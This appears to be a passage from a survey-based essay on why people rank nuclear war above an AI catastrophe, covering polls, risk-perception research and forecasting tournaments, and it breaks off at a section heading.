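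*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who saw the most risk in AI were less reluctant than others to give it weapons. We would expect the opposite if they mainly feared that AI would escape human command. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's risks to society, including unemployment, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to human existence.

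After adjusting for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and other differences, each extra point of perceived risk on the seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI. The researchers had predicted that people who saw more risk would support it less. The effect is small, since someone at the top of the risk scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. Perceived benefits had a much larger effect, at 0.45 points of support for each point.

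Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who consider AI powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it because they expect rivals to use it. Or a high risk rating may only mean that someone thinks AI is important, since people can see a technology as both promising and dangerous. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to almost everything. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. Confidence in the international order also went with more support for military AI, again contrary to the researchers' prediction and again by 0.10 points.

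The autonomous weapon was the least popular use of AI in every country, so people do care about human command. Yet people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive even of that weapon. The risk scale combined four worries, and only some were about losing control. The question also described a defensive system. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people who call AI risky want to keep it away from weapons.

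### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People could naturally conclude from this that governments have nuclear weapons under control, and so rank nuclear war lower, but they have no comparable record for AI.

The 80-year record without a large nuclear war is weaker evidence of control than it looks. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, cites the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that the chance of such a war is about 0.35% a year. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of 80 years without one is 0.9965⁸⁰, or about 76%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk, and the chance of at least one war in the next 75 years.

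| Chance of war each year | Chance of no war in 80 years | Chance of war in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0.35% | 76% | 23% |
| 1% | 45% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 78% |

Eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. The record alone does little to distinguish these two levels of risk, even though they imply very different futures, so people have to decide why no war happened.

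In *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, Knopf (2024) lists four explanations that scholars have offered for nuclear peace: deterrence, a lack of situations in which nuclear weapons would be useful, a moral taboo against them, and luck. Knopf thinks each has played some part.

The deterrence explanation is that nuclear weapons are so destructive that they make leaders careful. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes the theory of the "nuclear revolution", whose supporters hold that the weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. In Katzenstein's account, the economist Thomas Schelling similarly argued that decisions, not accidents, cause nuclear wars. Schelling compared leaders to pedestrians beside a busy road, who don't need to fear the traffic because they know better than to step into it.

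Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none had come close to nuclear war and that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, argue that many incidents did come close. Pelopidas later led a European research project on past nuclear incidents, which concluded that technical failures and breaches of protocol had sometimes prevented an explosion, so deterrence was not the only reason explosions were avoided (CORDIS, *The nuclear gamble*).

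An incident during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why it is hard to settle whether human judgement or luck has prevented nuclear war. American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, who never came close to firing. Even in the first version, one person could credit human judgement and another the luck of having Arkhipov on board. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not estimate how close each had come, because experts disagree so much on this.

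Deterrence and luck may also have prevented different kinds of war. Fear of retaliation can stop a leader from planning an attack, but it doesn't stop a warning system from reporting missiles that aren't there. Deterrence can also make false alarms more dangerous. Baum and colleagues note that keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice probably strengthens deterrence but raises the chance of an accidental launch.

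Research on near misses suggests that people are too quick to credit control. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterward, even if chance prevented the failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In an interview quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), Tinsley said that people protect their egos by crediting past events to their own control rather than to chance.

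According to one explanation published on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels without changing how likely people think it is. If the same happens with nuclear crises, someone could worry less about nuclear war after several close calls while still thinking it just as likely.

These findings show that feeling reassured by a narrow escape is poor evidence that anybody was in control, but they don't prove that luck prevented nuclear war. Chance clearly mattered in the events used in the hurricane studies, while historians dispute how much it mattered in 1962. If Tertrais is right, there were few real near misses for anyone to misread.

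The record has not reassured the public enough to move nuclear war down the list. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner found that Americans credit their country's nuclear arsenal with deterring attacks but are less sure how it affects their safety. People can believe that deterrence usually works and still rank nuclear war first, because a single failure would be enough to cause one.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence of control. Each year without a nuclear war has tested, to some degree, governments' ability to avoid one, but nobody has yet had to control the kind of AI system that people fear most.

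## Does group identity decide which risk people put first?

Group identity does little to explain why most Americans put nuclear war above AI, because Democrats and Republicans name nuclear war about equally often. It may explain more of the recent rise in liberals' concern about AI. Effective altruists and some AI specialists put AI first, but people choose to join those communities, so it's hard to tell whether membership shaped their views or their views led them to join.

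### How groups choose their dangers

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and Wildavsky, an anthropologist and a political scientist, start from the fact that people can't attend to every danger at once, so they have to decide which to guard against and which to ignore. In one of the book's examples, recounted in the New York Review of Books that September, a people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but the dangers they worried about and acted on were barrenness, bronchitis and lightning.

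Douglas and Wildavsky argue that a group chooses to worry about dangers that help it stay together. A voluntary group of equals has no firm leadership and can easily fall apart. If its members believe the outside world is corrupt and about to cause vast, irreversible harm, they have a reason to stay. A group with ranks and leaders has other ways to keep order, and it worries more about foreign enemies, crime and changes to the structure of society.

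The book's main examples are American environmental groups. According to *The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility*, the more hierarchical Sierra Club was willing to compromise between conservation and economic demands. The more egalitarian Friends of the Earth and the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, tended to stress possible disasters.

On this theory, nuclear war could worry both kinds of group, since it is a threat from foreign enemies and an irreversible disaster that powerful institutions might cause. An AI catastrophe caused by large companies seems a better match for the fears of egalitarian protest groups. But the book is about pollution and nuclear power, so this is only a guess at what the theory implies for AI.

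A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the theory "scanty and ill-tested" and complained that it played down objective facts. Most pollutants do cause discomfort or disease, whoever campaigns against them. The reviewer also asked why protest against nuclear weapons had surged in the early 1980s, although Americans had lived with the bomb for most of their lives. The new arms race seemed to explain the surge better than anything in social anthropology.

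### An experiment with an unfamiliar technology

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators turned this account of groups into a theory about individuals, called cultural cognition. According to this theory, people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups, because they find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is dangerous.

The researchers measure values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Communitarians put the community's needs ahead of individual freedom. Individualists tend to dismiss warnings about technological risks because accepting them would justify restrictions on markets. Hierarchical people tend to dismiss them because accepting them would mean questioning the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians accept the warnings more readily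 because they associate industry with inequality and selfishness.

In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. More than 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing of it, so few could have known what their political allies thought about it. Nanotechnology is therefore a better comparison for AI in its early years than a long-disputed subject such as gun control.

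The experiment took place in December 2006 and included 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about its possible benefits and one about its possible risks, in random order. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

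| Average rating (higher is more favourable) | Description only | With risks and benefits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical people | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |

The information hardly changed the overall average, but it moved people with different values in opposite directions. Individualists were slightly less favourable than communitarians among those who read only the description, but clearly more favourable among those who read both paragraphs. The widest split was between hierarchical individualists, whose average rose by 0.16, and egalitarian communitarians, whose average fell by 0.16.

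These effects are small, with even the widest split growing by only 0.32 points on a scale with a range of three. The growth in the gap between hierarchical people and egalitarians also passed only a lenient statistical test. If the information had no such effect, chance would still produce growth that large in the predicted direction up to one time in ten. Still, the experiment shows that an average can hide movement in opposite directions, so a warning about AI might divide the public without changing a poll's overall result.

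### Does better reasoning make people more partisan?

Kahan is best known for claiming that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their group's beliefs. If he is right, agreement among highly skilled AI researchers would be weaker evidence for their view than it seems.

The main evidence was an experiment in which people had to interpret a small table of results. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose crime fell in 220 of 300 cities that banned handguns, and in 105 of 130 cities that did not. The cities without a ban did better, because crime fell in 81% of them, compared with 73% of the cities with a ban. Someone who compared only 220 with 105 might think the ban worked.

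Kahan and his collaborators gave some people a table of numbers about gun control and others one about a skin cream. People with better number skills were more likely to interpret the skin cream table correctly, but they did better on the gun control table only when the right answer suited their politics. Braman (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, reports a related pattern for climate change, in which the members of the public who knew most about science and reasoned best about technical matters were the most divided along cultural lines.

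Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat the result with the tables. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan objected to some of the failures. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told two researchers that their study was not a replication, because it differed from his in how many participants it had and how widely those participants varied in number skills and politics. One of the two researchers accepted the point.

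Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to meet such objections. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study, and checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was suitable. Each participant interpreted a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People with better number skills were more accurate by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, politics made a bigger difference among people with below-average number skills (19 percentage points) than among the rest (2 points), although that contrast could be due to chance.

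Political identity still mattered. Participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their side, and 8 points more likely after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the policy. But this effect doesn't appear on every subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who interpreted tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics.

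There is some evidence that group identity affects how people interpret evidence, but little that skilled reasoners are more prone to this than others. Reviewers also disagree about how much cultural values explain differences in risk perception. According to *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, they explain only a limited part of these differences. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* reports that they explain more than education, income, personality or political ideology do. Both could be right if cultural values are the strongest of several weak predictors. Critics cited in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* also argue that the theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values and political ideology.

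### Do Democrats and Republicans rank the risks differently?

If party identity decided which catastrophe people put first, Democrats and Republicans should choose different causes of extinction. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three causes, Democrats and Republicans differed greatly over climate change but hardly at all over nuclear war.

| Share choosing each cause | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
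|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| A religious apocalypse | 5% | 11% | 19% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by 44 points on climate change, so party differences can be very large in a poll of this kind. On AI they differed by six points, with Republicans more likely to choose it. The sample included 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, so chance could produce a gap of about seven points after weighting.

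The limit of three choices may also have lowered the Democrats' figure for AI. More than half of them used one choice on climate change, which left fewer for other causes. Excluding climate change, AI received about 7% of Democrats' choices and 10% of Republicans'. With a difference that small, the poll is poor evidence of a partisan split over AI.

Six months later, in February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats said they were, compared with 37% of Republicans. The question didn't name AI, so the result doesn't show that the parties had changed places on it.

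Democrats may worry more about technology in general partly because they have less trust in the institutions that use it. In the same poll, only 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 50% of Republicans, and 47% trusted the military to do so, compared with 77% of Republicans. A Republican president was in office, so the parties might answer differently under a Democratic one. Democrats were also much more concerned about technology's effects on discrimination (70% against 44%), while Republicans were more concerned about its effects on moral values (75% against 63%). Cultural cognition would predict that each party worries most about harms to things it values, though people could also have these concerns without taking cues from their party.

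By 2026, a clearer divide over AI itself had appeared. Liberals had become much more worried than in 2023 about AI ending humanity, while conservatives had not. As in the nanotechnology experiment, two groups that started out alike had moved apart. But liberals were not randomly assigned to hear more about AI, so their increased worry could reflect distrust of the government, hostility to AI companies, better information or some mixture of these.

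It's unclear whether the politics of autumn 2026 changed how either party ranks AI catastrophe against nuclear war, because the prominent AI polls that season didn't include a question comparing the two. Even a wide party gap in concern about AI wouldn't show which risk either party puts first, since the party more worried about AI might also be more worried about nuclear weapons.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

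Religious groups differ in whether they expect the world to end, who they think will end it and whether they would welcome it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study in which the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues developed a questionnaire about these beliefs. It covers how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will, how much control people personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that the research included more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada.

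The 1,409 American adults who completed the main survey included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal or technological (such as unregulated AI). Participants rated how severe their assigned risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

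Nearly a third of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to think a divine force would end it, and they saw the end more positively than others. People with no religion expected neither divine intervention nor a happy outcome, and thought the end was further away.

People who thought the world would end soon, or that humans would cause the end, considered their assigned risk more severe. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking.

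People who saw the end of the world as good were more tolerant of the risks but also more willing to support extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers. Billet suggested to DW that people can bear a threat more easily if they believe that their own actions matter in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow.

The study doesn't show which risk any religious group puts first, because each person judged only one risk. The groups were also small, averaging about 47 people for each combination of religion and risk. Humans would cause both a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe, so a belief that humanity will destroy itself should raise concern about both. Religious belief may therefore affect how much people want done about global risks without changing how they rank AI against nuclear war.

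People may also say the world is ending without planning their lives around it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide thought the end was near. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them. Some answers about doomsday may express a person's outlook or identity more than a forecast.

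### Effective altruists and the professions

In surveys by Rethink Priorities, effective altruists have tended to rate AI risk as a higher priority than nuclear security, and the most engaged have tended to favour AI most. But effective altruists also look for problems that few other people are working on. A member could think nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe and still put AI first, because governments have worked on nuclear security for decades.

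AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risks, and safety researchers are the most worried. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination and surveillance, and some argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. This argument is about priorities, so we can't infer from it whether they consider nuclear war more likely than an AI catastrophe.

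The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives mixed evidence on whether nuclear arms-control specialists rate the danger of their own subject higher than other experts do. Nuclear experts and experts in other fields gave the same median probability of a nuclear catastrophe, but the nuclear experts thought extinction from nuclear weapons was about three times as likely as the other experts did. Studying nuclear weapons may make people more pessimistic about how a war would end without making them think a catastrophic war is more likely, although the tournament had too few nuclear experts to be sure.

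Rothman and Lichter (1987) offer a more political explanation in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*. After studying several US leadership groups, they argued that some leaders' worries about new technologies were partly a substitute for broader criticism of American society. Their subject was nuclear energy, so the study only suggests by analogy that ideology might affect professional opinion about AI.

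### Why members of a group agree

Members of a group may agree because like-minded people join it, because they use the same sources, because they would lose friends by disagreeing, or because their careers depend on the answer.

The nanotechnology study provides the most direct evidence that like-minded people select themselves. Among participants who received only the short description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Knowing about nanotechnology can't explain that, so it may not be what made them favor the technology.

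Kahan and colleagues concluded that some people were inclined both to learn about nanotechnology and to like it. They estimated that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualist values had a 63% chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10% for an African American who was average in other respects. AI safety, by contrast, probably attracts people who already fear the technology.

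People who share the same information can come to agree even if they all reason honestly. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* describes a survey of 1,500 American adults in which people with different cultural values disagreed about what most scientists believe about climate change, nuclear waste and handguns. Someone who hears only from worried AI researchers could likewise conclude that the whole field is worried. But different sources can't fully explain the disagreement, because participants in the nanotechnology experiment read the same two paragraphs and their opinions still diverged. In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed each other's forecasts.

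According to the social pressure argument, a person gains more from agreeing with friends than from being right about a global risk. Braman describes this as a conflict between each person's interest in sharing the beliefs of people close to them and everyone's interest in using the best science. One voter's opinion about AI has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe, but it could greatly affect how that voter gets along with colleagues. The evidence is indirect because the experiments measured whether identity affected people's answers, not whether anyone feared the consequences of disagreeing. A better test would compare community members' public statements with their anonymous forecasts.

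Career and funding interests have been an issue in the study of risk since it became a profession. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted in 1982 that Chauncey Starr, who wrote the paper usually credited with founding modern risk analysis, was vice chairman of an institute financed by electricity companies. Fischhoff, who led the founding psychometric study, had also written a book on acceptable risk with colleagues. Their funding from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came through Union Carbide's nuclear division, but the reviewer still considered the book an independent assessment. A funding link is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

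AI safety researchers need funders to take the danger seriously, while AI companies need customers to trust their products. In Field's survey of AI experts, people in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Their interests could explain this, but so could optimists preferring to work in industry. Among the general public, there is no sign that a job in technology makes people play down the danger. YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. However, few people in the first group can have worked on advanced AI.

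### Agreement after examining the question

A group may also agree because its members have examined the question and reached the right answer. Doctors overwhelmingly agree that smoking causes cancer, and few people attribute this to group loyalty. AI safety researchers could likewise say that they put AI first because they have spent years studying it.

Stagnaro and colleagues' work partly supports this reply, because people with better number skills read the tables more accurately even when the answer was unwelcome. But political identity affected skilled and unskilled people about equally, so expertise may improve judgement without removing the bias. Each table also had a correct answer that the researchers could check, unlike a forecast of human extinction.

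People who have examined the question disagree. Superforecasters spent months on it and gave much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than AI experts did. But superforecasters are also a community with its own habits, such as starting from base rates, which may work badly for a technology without precedent.

A group's agreement is stronger evidence when its members reached their views separately. Suppose three researchers must say whether a claim is true, each has a 70% chance of being right, and the claim initially seems as likely to be true as false. If they work separately and all agree, there is a 93% chance that they are right. If two of them copy the third, the chance is still 70%. AI safety researchers who worked through the arguments on their own provide more evidence than the same number who trust a few respected colleagues, but a survey that records only their conclusions doesn't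 show how respondents reached them.

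## What makes a ranking change?

Within weeks, events can change which dangers the public names, but headlines about AI have had small effects. A talk about AI risk changed the views of newcomers more than those of people who already knew the subject, and months of argument barely changed the views of forecasters who had studied it. These findings come from different groups answering different questions, so the comparison is rough.

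### War, Covid and ChatGPT

Since 2016, YouGov has repeatedly asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list.

| Share choosing each cause | Nuclear war | Climate change | A pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% |
| Just after Russia invaded Ukraine, 2022 | 61% | 41% | little change | 7% |
| 2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |

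Nuclear war and climate change were almost tied when YouGov (2022) questioned 1,747 adults in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. When YouGov repeated the question soon afterward, nuclear war had risen by 18 points and the other causes had hardly changed. Respondents in January had chosen only about two causes each, so many could have chosen another. They seem to have added nuclear war without dropping anything else. Support for government plans to deal with a nuclear war also rose, from 79% to 87%.

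AI's share rose from 7% to 17% over the next 15 months, and YouGov (2023) found that no other cause's share rose. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction shortly before the 2023 results came out. The poll can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the warnings.

Opinion about AI had started to change before then. In 2016, YouGov found that 27% of Britons wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI. By January 2022, 43% did. Over the same years, the share who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by only two points. People can take a danger more seriously for some time before they rank it in their top three.

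The latest wave appears to be from January 2025. Clive Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of British surveys, lists a sample of 2,225 adults. Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* reports that about two-thirds chose nuclear war, but gives no figure for AI. Shawcroft is vice-chair of a London group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

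Nuclear war came first in every wave, though events changed the size of its lead. Britons chose it almost nine times as often as AI just after the invasion, and about three times as often in 2023.

The share of people who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime also stayed about the same, between 9% and 11%, from 2022 to 2023. In YouGov's list question, people say which causes are the most likely, and they can change their answer without becoming more pessimistic overall.

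### Vivid examples or real evidence?

The availability heuristic could explain the jump in 2022. Nobody answering a poll can calculate the chance of a nuclear war, so people may judge it by how easily they can picture one. The invasion filled the news with images of war and talk of Russia's nuclear weapons. That would have made a nuclear war easier to imagine whether or not it had become more likely.

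Nuclear war probably did become more likely when Russia, which has thousands of warheads, started a major war in Ukraine, next to NATO countries. A careful forecaster would also have raised the estimate. The nuclear experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2024 thought a wider war would sharply raise the risk.

A small change in people's probability estimates can also produce a large change in this kind of poll. Suppose someone thinks a pandemic has a 2% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 1.5% chance, and ranks two other causes above both. If the invasion raises their estimate for nuclear war to 2.5%, nuclear war enters their top three. An 18-point jump could therefore come from many people making small, reasonable adjustments.

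Covid-19 tested the heuristic. By January 2022 Britons had lived through almost two years of a deadly pandemic, so the danger was easy to recall. Yet the share choosing a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction was only three points higher than in 2016. Many people may have concluded that a pandemic can kill millions without threatening the species. If so, they were learning from evidence. But people drew different lessons from the response to Covid. When YouGov asked how it had affected their confidence that humanity would survive an extinction threat, 19% said their confidence had risen, 25% said it had fallen and 45% said it was unchanged.

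The result is evidence against the simplest version of the heuristic, in which any vivid disaster makes extinction from that cause seem more likely. A narrower version could still be true, in which vividness matters only when it helps people imagine the end of humanity. Pictures of a nuclear war do that, but memories of lockdowns and hospital wards may not.

If availability were the whole explanation, concern should also fade when the news moves on. The share of Britons choosing nuclear war fell six points between early 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 it was higher than ever. The war was still going on, so either explanation could account for that.

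American concern about AI is a better example of fading. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024, the figure was 36% in another YouGov survey, reported by the trade publication MarketingProfs. AI systems had become more capable in the meantime, so people who judged the danger by the technology's abilities had little reason to worry less. Fewer alarming headlines could explain the fall, or more experience of using AI without anything terrible happening. Concern later rose again among liberals.

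Events since 2025 may have changed the British figures. After the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, YouGov found that 53% of Britons thought another world war likely within five to ten years, 12 points more than in April 2025. YouGov did not ask about extinction, but the response to the invasion of Ukraine suggests that nuclear war's share would rise too.

### What headlines change

Experiments can show a message's effect because researchers decide at random who sees it, whereas polls taken before and after an event can't show what would have happened without it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. They ran the first and third in the United States and the second in both the United States and Britain.

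One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Some questions were about whether AI would cause an outcome or be capable of causing it (labelled "capability" in the table). Others were about how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how significant it would be if it happened. Because the researchers tested many hypotheses, they applied a correction that makes it harder for a chance result to count as statistically significant. The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential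 risk.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Capability: existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability: existential risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability: immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability: immediate risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
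| Capability: immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact: immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but close |
| Impact: immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top.

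The headlines did not consistently lower ratings of immediate risks, which counts against some critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The only rating that fell was the perceived impact of those risks in the second experiment, and that result did not recur in the larger third one. Most of the other ratings rose slightly. Participants in every group of the third experiment also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

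The distraction could still happen in institutions, because a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between two dangers that a reader can worry about at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that these experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that reading about one danger need not reduce concern about another, so news about AI could narrow the gap with nuclear war by raising concern about AI alone. However, the researchers did not ask about nuclear war, participants read only five headlines, and the paper doesn't report whether the effect lasted.

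The choice of argument may matter too. The research group AI Impacts showed Americans various arguments for AI risk in what it called a casual survey. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that appeals to expert opinion did the least to raise people's estimates of the danger, while arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did the most. This suggests that public statements signed by famous scientists may persuade people less than other arguments would, although a signed statement that makes the front page may work differently from a paragraph in a survey.

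When people AI Impacts surveyed were also given counterarguments, they tended to lower their estimates instead of raising them. A one-sided message may therefore lose some of its effect once people hear the other side.

### A talk to a willing audience

A live audience at Harvard heard a much longer case in March 2026. Soares, who heads a research institute that warns about AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the existential risk from AI. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

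| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers moved further than the other groups, probably because they had heard fewer of the arguments before. A lower starting point doesn't explain the difference, since all four groups started with similar estimates. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

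These people had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an audience that expects to be convinced may be easier to move than the general public. Even before the talk, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, about ten times the AI researchers' median in Grace and colleagues' survey. People answering the Harvard question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

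About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first. If some of those 40 left because they found the case weak, the results overstate the talk's effect. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The survey had no question about the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, so it can't show whether anyone's ranking changed.

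### Two months of argument between opposing sides

The Harvard results and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both suggest that the people who know most about AI risk are the hardest to persuade. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about as far apart after four months of discussion as they were before. Some readers objected that the participants had too many other questions to consider, or that the AI experts had not known the best arguments.

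The Forecasting Research Institute designed a second study to meet these objections. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

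The study lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read material on why AI might be dangerous and could question specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

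Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

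The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments was close to what the other side had written. The sceptics knew that their opponents feared AI systems would seek power and resources whatever the systems' goals were. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require many things to go wrong in a short time.

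### Which answers would change their minds?

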